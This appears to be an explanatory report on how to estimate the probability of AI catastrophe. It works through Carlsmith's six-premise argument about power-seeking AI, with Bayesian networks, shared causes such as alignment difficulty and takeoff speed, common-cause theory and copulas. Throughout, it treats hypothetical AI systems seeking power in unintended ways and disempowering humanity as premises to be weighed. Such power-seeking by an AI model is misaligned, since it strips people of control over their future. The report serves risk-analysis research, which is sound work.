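# Shared causes as parent nodes in probabilistic models of AI catastrophe

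## Multi-step arguments for AI catastrophe and the basics of Bayesian networks

People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often argue in steps: someone builds very capable AI systems, the systems pursue goals that nobody intended, they gain power, and humanity loses control of its future. Each step is a premise that will turn out to be true or false. An author who wants a single probability for the whole argument gives each premise a probability and multiplies them. Another way to get this number is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. Modellers can use it to show that several premises depend on the same unknown.

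Three unknowns recur in the literature on AI risk. Timelines describe when developers build AI able to cause a catastrophe. Takeoff speed is how long AI then takes to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Alignment difficulty is how much work it takes to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. In this report, a driver is any unknown feature of the world that, like these three, changes the probability of two or more premises.

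### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a now-standard version of the argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that AI systems would seize power and bring about an existential catastrophe by 2070. He loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He considered only systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would bring them. He called these APS systems, for "Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware".

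The table shortens Carlsmith's premises and lists his probabilities. The labels come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique that treats Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation of the argument.

| | Premise (by 2070) | Label | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | Possibility | 65% | 65% |
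| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | Power-Seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
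| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third label needs some care because premise 3 is a yes-or-no claim comparing two kinds of system, whereas alignment difficulty as a driver is an amount of work.

Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5% and asked readers to hold it very lightly. Using low and high values for all six premises gave him a range from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire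 future in the double digits, though that estimate has no 2070 deadline and covers more than the six-premise route.

### The chain rule and how people misuse it

Carlsmith attached a condition to every premise after the first. His 40% for premise 5 is therefore not the chance that AI disempowers humanity. It is the chance of disempowerment in a world where the first four premises have already come true, and where misaligned systems have already done damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. Multiplying numbers of this kind is legitimate because of the chain rule of probability, which for three events reads:

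P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule is exact. By definition, P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C given A and B) is P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B). If we substitute these fractions into the right-hand side, everything cancels except P(A and B and C). The derivation does not require the events to be independent, so the rule holds even when they are strongly dependent.

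The error enters when someone supplies P(C) where the rule requires P(C given A and B). P(C) on its own is a marginal probability, the probability of one event averaged over everything else that is uncertain. Premises 3 and 4 show how much the substitution can matter. Suppose that premises 1 and 2 hold. Carlsmith then gives premise 3 a probability of 40%, and premise 4 a probability of 65% if premise 3 is true. He had no need to say how likely premise 4 is if premise 3 is false, so take 10% as an invented figure. The marginal probability of premise 4 is

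0.40 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.32

The probability that both premises are true is 0.40 × 0.65, or 26%. A forecaster who asks only how likely large-scale power-seeking is, without first supposing that alignment has proved hard, will answer 32%, multiply it by 40%, and arrive at about 13%. That is half the right figure. A forecaster who makes the same slip at several steps loses a further share at each one, so long as the premises tend to be true together. (If the truth of one premise made the next less likely, the error would run the other way.)

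Thorstad restates all six premises as unconditional claims and mentions the change in a footnote. This doesn't weaken his argument, because he disputes the reasoning behind particular premises and doesn't assign them probabilities. But a reader who assigned probabilities to his versions and multiplied them would make this mistake.

The best-known complaint about long chains is in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. His example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and concluded that his chance of being nominated was about 2%. Once Trump had cleared the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably judged the later hurdles using his original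 picture of the race, which would already have been proved wrong if Trump had cleared the first four. He added that knowing to allow for the earlier steps is only a partial defence, because people revise their views far less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

One election is weak evidence for a general bias, and Yudkowsky himself allowed that a low starting estimate for Trump might have been reasonable. His criticism can also be mistaken. He offered as his most egregious example a set of estimates by Jeff Kaufman of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Readers cannot tell from a list of percentages alone whether each is conditional on the earlier steps, and Kaufman answered, in a reply attached to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, that all of his were and that he had merely failed to make this clear.

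Carlsmith knew of the complaint and raised three worries about his own method. People may struggle to imagine updating on the earlier premises, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each added premise lowers the product. And the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even if there were no strong incentive to do so. For this last reason, he described his product as a lower bound and said he would probably raise it by a percentage point or two.

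Shortening the argument does not remove the problem because, as Carlsmith pointed out, a forecaster who uses very few premises, or estimates the conclusion directly, can lose sight of how many separate things have to happen. The number of steps is also partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) divides a similar argument into four claims (preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences), with no counterpart to the premise about incentives. Carlsmith tried a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The 35% is lower than his earlier 40% for premise 3 because it no longer assumes strong incentives. The agreement between the two totals is weak support because he deliberately made his numbers consistent across versions. He also doubted that the exercise did much to reduce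 bias, since he was by then used to thinking in six steps.

*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) later reported how superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, judged the six premises of Carlsmith's argument. Their median probabilities were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their median direct estimate of the probability that all six were true was 1%, five times as high. Poor conditioning could produce this gap, but so could the use of medians, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products, even when every member reasons perfectly.

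### Where the shared causes are in the argument

Even if a forecaster conditions correctly at every step, the six numbers don't show why the premises depend on one another. Carlsmith's reasons for his numbers suggest that the same few unknowns affect several premises. His doubt about premise 4 comes partly from expecting "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the problem before the really damaging ones. He also doubts premise 5 partly because humanity may manage to contain the damage, especially if takeoff is slow. Takeoff speed affects both premises because, as he explains elsewhere in the report, the world has less time to experience alignment failures and correct them when capabilities climb quickly.

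A reader who expects a much faster takeoff than Carlsmith does should therefore change at least two of his numbers. The reader can't tell from the list how much to change them, because each figure is an average over fast and slow takeoffs, and Carlsmith did not publish the separate estimates.

### Variables, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network consists of variables, each with a list of possible states, and arrows between them. A premise is a variable with two states, true and false; takeoff speed might have the states "fast" and "slow". An arrow from one variable to another makes the first a parent, or parent node, of the second. It means that the modeller gives the second variable's probabilities separately for each state of the first. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting variable. For every variable, the modeller fills in a conditional probability table, which lists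 the variable's probabilities for each combination of its parents' states.

The smallest possible example has an arrow from premise 3 to premise 4 and assumes, as before, that premises 1 and 2 hold. Premise 3 has no parent, so its table has a single row, with 40% for true and 60% for false. The table for premise 4 has two rows.

| Premise 3 | Premise 4 true | Premise 4 false |
|---|---|---|
| True | 65% | 35% |
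| False | 10% | 90% |

The top row is Carlsmith's. The bottom row is invented, and his method doesn't need it because it multiplies the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones are true. A Bayesian network needs both rows, but with them we can calculate more than the 26% probability that both premises are true. We can also calculate the probability of premise 4 whether or not premise 3 is true, which is 32%, and reason backwards from premise 4 to premise 3. If misaligned systems did seek power on a large scale, the probability that premise 3 was true would rise from 40% to 0.26 ÷ 0.32, or about 81%. Inference can run in either direction along an arrow, but modellers usually draw arrows from cause to effect because the tables are then easier to fill in.

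With more variables, the probability of any complete set of states is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. This is the chain rule with some of the conditions left out. The full chain rule conditions each variable on all the earlier ones, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 probabilities for six true-or-false premises. Many of these are trivial for Carlsmith's premises. For example, if nobody can build APS systems, no APS system seeks power. If each premise depended directly only on the one before it, 11 probabilities would be enough.

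Conditional independence allows a modeller to drop a condition from a probability. Two events A and B are conditionally independent given a third, C, if, once C is known, learning B does not change the probability of A, so that P(A given B and C) = P(A given C). In a Bayesian network, every variable is conditionally independent, given its parents, of all other variables except those downstream of it. Leaving out an arrow is therefore an assumption about the world that may be false.

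Larger networks combine three basic shapes. In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. For example, alignment difficulty affects whether deployed systems seek power, which affects whether humanity ends up disempowered. If difficulty affected disempowerment only through power-seeking, then someone who already knew how much power-seeking had occurred would learn nothing more about disempowerment from the difficulty. Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that the effect runs only through power-seeking, since he thinks that people who have not solved the technical problem will also struggle to correct failures. A modeller who agreed would add an arrow directly from difficulty to disempowerment.

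In a common-cause structure, one parent variable has arrows into two others. For example, a fast takeoff allows fewer warning shots and leaves less time to respond to a failure, so takeoff speed is a parent of both. While the speed is unknown, learning about either effect gives evidence about the other. Once the speed is known, learning about one gives no further evidence about the other if nothing else connects them.

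A common effect reverses the arrows of a common cause, so two parents point into one variable. For example, strong incentives and high alignment difficulty both make it more likely that someone deploys a misaligned system. The two might initially be unrelated, but they become related once we learn that such a deployment has happened. Evidence that the incentives were overwhelming would then partly explain the deployment, which would weaken the case that alignment was hard.

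As Carlsmith describes it, takeoff speed has the form of a common cause. A modeller can draw it as a parent of premises 4 and 5, with its own probabilities and separate rows for fast and slow takeoff in both premises' tables. Alternatively, the modeller can leave it out of the diagram and give the pair a number, such as a correlation coefficient, that measures how strongly the two premises tend to be true or false together. Six premises make fifteen such pairs. The same choice arises for any cause that several premises share.

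## How a shared parent makes premises dependent

Suppose that one driver, Z, is a parent of every premise in an argument, and that no arrows run between the premises. The premises are then conditionally independent given Z. For example, Z might be alignment difficulty, with the states "hard" and "easy". To find the probability that every premise is true in a world where alignment is hard, we multiply the premises' probabilities in that world. We do the same for a world where alignment is easy. Since we don't know which world is ours, we average the two products, weighting each by the probability of its world.

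The same procedure works for any number of premises and states. Let p₁(z) be the probability that the first premise is true when the driver is in state z, p₂(z) the same for the second premise, and so on. Then

P(all n premises true) = Σ P(z) × p₁(z) × p₂(z) × ... × pₙ(z)

where the sum runs over the states of Z. Statisticians call a weighted average of this kind a mixture. It follows from the rule for multiplying probabilities in a Bayesian network, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014). Here the rule gives P(z) × p₁(z) × ... × pₙ(z) for each state of Z, and adding these products up gives the formula.

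The formula multiplies the premises' probabilities within each state of the parent and then averages the products across states. A forecaster who multiplies marginal probabilities has averaged each premise's probability separately before multiplying, which usually gives a different answer.

### One driver and three premises

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three premises has probability 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. These numbers are invented.

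| | Hard | Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given premise is true | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The first two are true | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| All three are true | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.26 |

Each of the three premises has a marginal probability of 0.5, so multiplying the marginals gives 0.125. The true joint probability is 0.26, slightly more than twice as high. Almost all of it (0.256) comes from the hard world.

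The gap widens as the argument gets longer. With six premises of the same kind, the product of the marginals is about 1.6% and the joint probability is about 13%.

The driver makes the premises more likely to be true or false together without making any single premise more likely. The probability that all three are false is therefore also 0.26 instead of 0.125. If a catastrophe needed only one of three things to happen, its probability would be 0.875 under independence but 0.74 with the shared driver. A shared driver of this kind raises the probability that every premise holds, which an argument like Carlsmith's needs, above the product of the marginals, but it lowers the probability that at least one of several separate routes leads to disaster.

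### What each true premise reveals about the driver

The chain rule gives the same 0.26, as 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.765. The second and third factors are higher than 0.5 because a true premise is evidence that alignment is hard. Each premise is four times as likely to be true in the hard world as in the easy one, so by Bayes' rule each true premise multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by four. The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 64 to 1.

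| Premises found true so far | Probability that alignment is hard | Probability that the next premise is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Two | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| Three | 0.985 | 0.791 |

The last column is the belief in "hard" times 0.8, plus the belief in "easy" times 0.2. It rises towards 0.8 but can't exceed it, because even someone certain that alignment is hard would give the next premise only 0.8.

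In this example, the first premise makes the second more likely only by changing what we should believe about the world in which both would happen. No premise causes another. People miss this when they judge each step from scratch. Even if they remember to assume that the earlier premises are true, they may still picture the later ones happening in the world they originally expected.

Yudkowsky's criticism of Nate Silver's forecast for Donald Trump has this form, and the invented numbers above illustrate how large the effect might be. In this example, the driver is Trump's underlying appeal to Republican voters, which is strong or weak with equal probability. He clears each of the six hurdles with probability 0.8 if his appeal is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so every hurdle has a marginal probability of 50%, as in Silver's list. After four successes, the chance that he clears the remaining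 two is about 64%. Silver's figures implied 25%, and prediction markets at the time gave 74%. Nobody fitted the 0.8 and 0.2 to the election, so the closeness to the market price is not evidence for them, but the example shows that one plausible driver can produce most of the gap.

An anonymous comment below Yudkowsky's post applies the idea to Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics, which implied roughly a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. The commenter argued that if it did go well, there would probably be an explanation other than luck. Perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make many later failures less likely, such as nobody ever developing the technology for revival. The commenter doubted that even someone who conditions every figure, as Kaufman did, could search for such explanations afresh at each of about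 thirty steps. In a Bayesian network, the modeller only has to name the explanation once, as a parent node, and its effect is then calculated for every step.

None of this shows that Carlsmith's 5.1% is too low. His figures are conditional probabilities, like 0.5, 0.68 and 0.765 in the example. If each one fully accounts for what we would learn from the earlier premises being true, their product is already correct, and raising it to allow for a shared driver would count the same evidence twice.

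### How much dependence a driver creates

For two premises, the joint probability is the average of p₁(Z) × p₂(Z) over the states of the driver. The product of the marginals is the average of p₁(Z) times the average of p₂(Z). The difference between these two quantities is, by definition, the covariance of p₁(Z) and p₂(Z), a measure of how far the two probabilities rise and fall together as the driver changes:

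P(both true) − P(first true) × P(second true) = Cov(p₁(Z), p₂(Z))

When the driver has only two states, the covariance takes a simple form, which the philosopher Gábor Hofer-Szabó derives in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*:

P(hard) × P(easy) × [p₁(hard) − p₁(easy)] × [p₂(hard) − p₂(easy)]

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, which is the difference between 0.34 and 0.25.

The four terms multiply, so the dependence is small if any one of them is small. If the driver moved each premise's probability only between 0.4 and 0.6, the excess would fall from 0.09 to 0.01, and the joint probability of all three premises would be 0.14, close to the 0.125 expected under independence. Many unknowns affect several premises slightly, and a modeller can leave most of them out of the diagram with little loss of accuracy.

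The driver must also be uncertain. If P(hard) is 1, P(easy) is 0 and the covariance vanishes, however strongly difficulty affects the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* illustrates this with atoms. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had reconstructed the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms as an argument from a common cause, but atoms are always present, so their presence cannot make events correlated. Two forecasters can therefore agree about every causal link and still disagree about dependence. A forecaster who is sure that alignment is hard should treat the three premises as independent, each with probability 0.8, and can simply multiply, while one who is unsure has to account for the dependence between them.

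The covariance is an absolute amount, so the ratio is often more informative when an argument's final probability is small. The next table uses the same 0.8 and 0.2 for three premises and varies only the probability that alignment is hard.

| P(hard) | Each marginal | Product of marginals | True joint probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.206 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.018 | 0.058 | 3.3 |
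| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.26 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.405 | 0.462 | 1.1 |

The covariance between the two premises is the same whether the dangerous state has a 10% or a 90% probability, but multiplying marginals produces a far larger proportional error at 10%. Ignoring the driver therefore misleads forecasters most when they think the dangerous state is unlikely but far from negligible. Most of the risk then comes from that state, and the product of the marginals doesn't show this.

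Even a strong shared cause produces only moderate dependence between its effects. Hofer-Szabó gives a proof, which he credits to Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti, that two effects of a common cause always covary less with each other than either does with the cause. In the example, each premise has a covariance of 0.15 with "hard", and the premises have a covariance of 0.09 with each other.

### Reichenbach's common-cause principle

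The philosopher Hans Reichenbach reasoned in the opposite direction, from a correlation to what could explain it. His common-cause principle, published in the posthumous *The Direction of Time* (1956), holds that if two events occur together more often than their separate probabilities imply, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the two events must be independent of each other both when the cause is present and when it is absent, and each must be more likely with the cause than without it. Reichenbach described the two independence conditions by saying that the cause "screens off" one event from the other.

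He imagined a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the shared meals raise this to 7.3%. When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted rises from 10% to about 88%. The remaining 12% or so is the probability that they fell ill for separate reasons.

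Philosophers dispute the principle, especially for quantum mechanics, where some correlations seem to have no common cause that screens them off. A modeller who draws a driver above two premises doesn't need the principle, because the modeller reasons from cause to correlation. Reichenbach proved that his conditions imply a positive correlation. This result is the two-state covariance formula with both differences positive.

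Reasoning in the other direction, from a correlation to a shared cause, is much less secure. Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó (2008), in *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, proved that a family of possible causes fits any given correlation between two events. In the example, two premises have marginals of 0.5 and a joint probability of 0.34. A driver with two equally likely states, which give each premise a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, produces these figures. So does a driver with a 26% chance of being in a state that makes both premises certain, and that otherwise leaves each at 0.32. If a third premise of the same kind is added, the two drivers give different probabilities that all three hold (0.26 and 0.29), so pairwise coefficients alone would not distinguish them. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues also showed that, mathematically, a common cause can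 always be added for each pair in any finite set of correlated pairs. A modeller therefore needs some reason beyond the correlations to believe in a particular driver, such as an account of how takeoff speed affects warning shots.

Screening off is the assumption most likely to fail in an argument about AI. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes a useful chemical 80% of the time and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. Given that the process is running, both appear with probability 0.8, but if they were independent the probability would be 0.64. Clark Glymour, another philosopher, objected that no such factory exists. But screening off can also fail in ordinary cases. If one region of a dartboard lies inside another, a dart that hits the inner region also hits the outer one. There may be no earlier cause that screens off these two events,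 because they overlap by definition.

Carlsmith's premises overlap in this way. Premise 5, that power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity, cannot be true if premise 4, that large-scale power-seeking occurs, is false. Knowing how hard alignment is, or how fast takeoff is, would not make the two independent. Redefining the terms of the mixture formula solves this problem. Let p₂(z) be the probability of the second premise given state z and the truth of the first, p₃(z) the probability of the third given state z and the truth of the first two, and so on. The formula then applies the chain rule within each state and is exact without assuming independence.

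With these conditional terms, the covariance is now the error made by a forecaster who supposes the first premise true, as the chain rule requires, but forgets to update the driver's probability. Invented figures that match Carlsmith's own illustrate how large this error could be. Suppose that premises 1 to 3 are true and that fast and slow takeoffs are then equally likely. Let premise 4 have probability 0.8 under a fast takeoff and 0.5 under a slow one, which averages to his 65%. Given premise 4, let premise 5 have probability 0.6 under a fast takeoff and 0.2 under a slow one, which averages to his 40%. But once premise 4 has come true, the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 50% to 62%, so premise 5 should get about 45%. Carlsmith's total would then rise from 5.1% to 5.7%. This is a modest correction for one driver and one pair of premises, and it applies only if he arrived at his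 40% without updating on takeoff speed.

A driver can also fail to screen off its effects if the modeller describes it too coarsely. Suppose that "hard" covers two equally likely cases, one in which each premise has probability 0.95 and one in which each has 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but the premises remain dependent within the "hard" state, which raises the overall probability of all three from 0.26 to 0.29. The same happens if the modeller leaves out a second driver of the premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two events with two separate common causes will generally stay correlated after we learn the state of only one cause.

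### When the joint probability rises and when it falls

A driver can have any number of states. If moving it in one direction never makes any premise less likely, the joint probability of the premises is at least the product of their marginals. For two premises, this is Chebyshev's association inequality, which Jakubowski (2020), in *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality*, states as follows: two non-decreasing functions of one random variable never have a negative covariance.

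His proof compares two possible worlds, drawn independently at random, with difficulties x and y. Neither premise is less likely in the harder world, so p₁(x) − p₁(y) and p₂(x) − p₂(y) never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative. The covariance is half the average of that product. In the example, the two worlds differ half the time, and the product is then 0.36, so the average is 0.18 and the covariance is 0.09, as before. Jakubowski also proved that the covariance is zero only if one of the two functions is constant, meaning that the driver makes no difference to one of the premises across the states it might actually be in.

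*An inequality for correlated measurable functions* (Zucca, 2007) proves the corresponding result for any number of non-negative functions that move together. Probabilities are never negative, so the result covers three or more premises whose probabilities move together. Zucca applied it to a cycling time trial in which the riders set their times independently. A rider's chance of beating every rival is at least the product of the chances of beating each one, because the rider's own time is a shared cause of all the comparisons. If six riders are evenly matched and ties are impossible, each has a one-in-six chance of winning, while multiplying the even chances of beating each of the five rivals gives only one in 32.

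The joint probability also cannot exceed the smallest marginal, because the premises cannot all be true more often than the least likely one is. In the three-premise example this ceiling is 0.5, and the driver would reach it only by making every premise certain in one state and impossible in the other. Hofer-Szabó presents a proof by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen that two events with a two-state common cause always occur together only if the cause is deterministic in this way. When the marginals differ, a driver with more states can reach the ceiling. Suppose that difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and that three premises become true when it passes 10, 50 and 70. Their marginals are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, with a product of 0.135, but the first two are true whenever the third is, so the joint probability is 0.3.

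A shared parent can also make premises negatively correlated. Suppose that difficult alignment makes deployed systems more likely to seek power but makes developers less willing to deploy them. If the power-seeking premise has probability 0.8 in the hard world and 0.2 in the easy one, and the deployment premise has 0.2 and 0.8, both marginals are still 0.5. The probability that both are true is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in either world, compared with 0.25 under independence. The covariance is −0.09, so a forecaster who multiplied the marginals would overestimate the risk. If two premises become more likely as difficulty increases and a third becomes less likely, the joint probability of all three is 0.08, compared with 0.125 under independence.

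When premises have several drivers, it matters whether each driver raises or lowers each premise's probability. Jakubowski notes that the one-variable inequality is central to the proof that independent random variables are "associated", meaning that any two functions that never decrease in any of the variables have a covariance of at least zero. So if the drivers are independent of one another and none lowers a premise's probability as it moves towards its more dangerous end, multiplying marginals cannot overstate the joint probability. A single driver that raises some premises and lowers others removes this guarantee, and the modeller then has to work out the sum.

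## Parent nodes compared with correlation coefficients and copulas

A modeller who suspects that premises depend on one another, but doesn't want to name a shared cause, can choose a correlation coefficient for each pair and build a joint distribution from these coefficients. Credit-risk analysts often do something similar to estimate how likely many borrowers are to default together.

The usual number is the correlation coefficient. For two events with marginal probabilities p₁ and p₂, it is

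[P(both true) − p₁ × p₂] ÷ √[p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)]

The numerator is the covariance from the previous section, and dividing by the denominator rescales it to lie between −1 and 1. In the example with three premises and one driver, each pair has a covariance of 0.09 and the denominator is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.36.

### From normal variables to true-or-false premises

A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen dependence. The Gaussian copula borrows its dependence from the normal distribution, or bell curve. Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, describe how analysts adapt it to events that either happen or don't. For an argument made of premises, the steps are:

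1. Give each premise its marginal probability.
2. Choose a correlation for each pair of premises.
3. Draw one random number for each premise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the numbers have suitable correlations with one another.
4. Count a premise as true if its number falls below a cutoff, and place the cutoff so that this happens as often as the marginal probability requires. The cutoff is 0 for a premise with probability 50%, −0.25 for 40% and 1.64 for 95%.

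The modeller repeats the last two steps many times. The share of draws in which every premise is true estimates the probability of the whole argument.

Step 1 needs marginal probabilities, so a modeller can't use Carlsmith's conditional figures. Adding positive correlations to them would count the same dependence twice.

In step 3, the premises are less correlated than the normal variables behind them, because recording only whether a variable is above or below the cutoff discards most of the information in it. Two premises that each have probability 0.5 have a correlation of 0.36 only if their normal variables have a correlation of about 0.54. If the modeller enters 0.36 for the normal variables by mistake, the premises' correlation falls to 0.23 and the probability that all three are true is 0.21 instead of 0.26.

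The gap is wider for rare events. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (Mori, 2026) fitted a model of this kind to the yearly defaults of companies that Moody's rated between 1920 and 2023. The normal variables had a correlation of 0.136, but the defaults themselves, each with a probability of about 1.2% a year, had a correlation of only 0.015. A reader told that two risks have "a correlation of 0.1" therefore needs to know which of these correlations is meant.

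### Three premises are more than three pairs

Suppose we toss two fair coins. Premise A is that the first lands heads, premise B is that the second lands heads, and premise C is that the two coins match. Each premise has probability 0.5. Every pair is uncorrelated, since we learn nothing from one coin about whether the other matches it. All three premises are true when both coins land heads, which has probability 0.25. If premise C is instead that the coins differ, the marginals and correlations stay the same, but the three premises can no longer all be true. A forecaster who took "uncorrelated" to mean "independent" would put the probability that all three are true at 0.125 in both cases.

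Positive correlations leave a similar gap. In the example with a driver, each premise has probability 0.5 and each pair is true together with probability 0.34. The probability that all three are true could then be anything from 0.18 to 0.34. It can't exceed 0.34 because whenever all three are true, each pair is true too. It can't fall below 0.18 because the first premise has probability 0.5 and is true together with each of the other two with probability 0.34, so those two cases must overlap with probability at least 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.5 = 0.18.

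Wong and Ben Chaouch avoid the copula by treating the probability of every combination of outcomes as an unknown and searching for values that fit the requested marginals and correlations. In one example, with marginals of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and correlations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, their program returned a distribution in which all three events happen with probability 0.169. They note that such solutions are generally not unique. In this example, any probability from 0.143 to 0.196 for all three events would fit.

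Marginals and pairwise correlations leave more of the joint distribution undetermined as the number of premises grows. As the first section showed, a full description of six true-or-false premises takes 63 probabilities. Six marginals and fifteen correlations fix 21 quantities, leaving 42 open. The Gaussian copula sets these by assumption, and other models with the same marginals and correlations set them differently. In each row of the next table, every premise has probability 0.5 and every pair has a correlation of 0.36. The last row uses the second driver from the discussion of Reichenbach's principle.

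| Source of the dependence | All of three premises true | All of six premises true |
|---|---|---|
| A driver that is hard or easy with equal probability, giving each premise 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| A Gaussian copula | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| A driver with a 26% chance of making every premise certain, and otherwise giving each 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

A critic who knew all six marginals and fifteen correlations could not tell whether the modeller's answer should be 13% or 27%. Treating the premises as independent would give 1.6%, so any of the three models improves on ignoring the dependence, but the choice among them can still double the result. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods from other industries, lists the difficulty of selecting an appropriate copula as one of the method's main drawbacks.

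### Coefficients that no distribution can have

The correlation coefficient between two events usually can't reach 1, because they can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens. Suppose two events have probabilities 0.95 and 0.40. The probability that both happen is at most 0.40, and it would be 0.38 if they were independent, so their covariance is at most 0.02. Dividing by the product of their standard deviations, 0.107, gives a maximum correlation of about 0.19, and the minimum is about −0.28. An expert who thinks the two events are strongly linked might suggest a correlation of 0.6, which is impossible with these probabilities.

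*Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) proves these bounds using a single random number that decides both events. The difficulty scale in the previous section works the same way, with premises becoming true one after another as difficulty passes their thresholds. So we get the upper bound when one variable determines all the events.

Some pairs of Carlsmith's premises are, by definition, as strongly correlated as their marginal probabilities allow. Suppose, as in the first section, that premise 4 (large-scale power-seeking) has a marginal probability of 0.32, and that 40% of such cases lead to the disempowerment in premise 5, giving it a marginal probability of 0.128. Premise 5 can't be true without premise 4, so the correlation is the highest possible for these marginals, yet it is only 0.56, which many readers would call moderate. To reproduce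 it, a Gaussian copula needs a correlation of 1 between the two underlying normal variables, which makes them the same variable. Every other premise must then have the same normal correlation with premise 4 as with premise 5, even if the modeller believes the two should differ.

Coefficients can also be inconsistent with one another. Wong and Ben Chaouch tried to simulate three events with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, and with correlations of 0.1 between the first and second, 0.4 between the first and third, and 0.8 between the second and third. Each correlation is within the limits for its pair. Using these values directly for the normal variables gave event correlations of about 0.05, 0.21 and 0.57. They then calculated the normal correlation each pair needed, and got 0.20, 0.86 and 0.99. But if two variables have correlations of 0.86 and 0.99 with a third, their correlation with each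 other must be at least 0.78, so it can't be 0.20 and no set of normal variables fits. The nearest workable version produced event correlations of 0.14, 0.37 and 0.62.

Changing the copula would not have helped, because no joint distribution has the correlations they requested. A correlation of 0.4 between the first and third events is so close to the maximum possible that the third happens almost every time the first does. For the same reason, the second happens almost every time the third does. The first and second must then occur together at least 19.8% of the time, but the requested correlation of 0.1 implies they do so 15.8% of the time. Few people would spot this conflict from the three coefficients, and an argument with six premises has fifteen.

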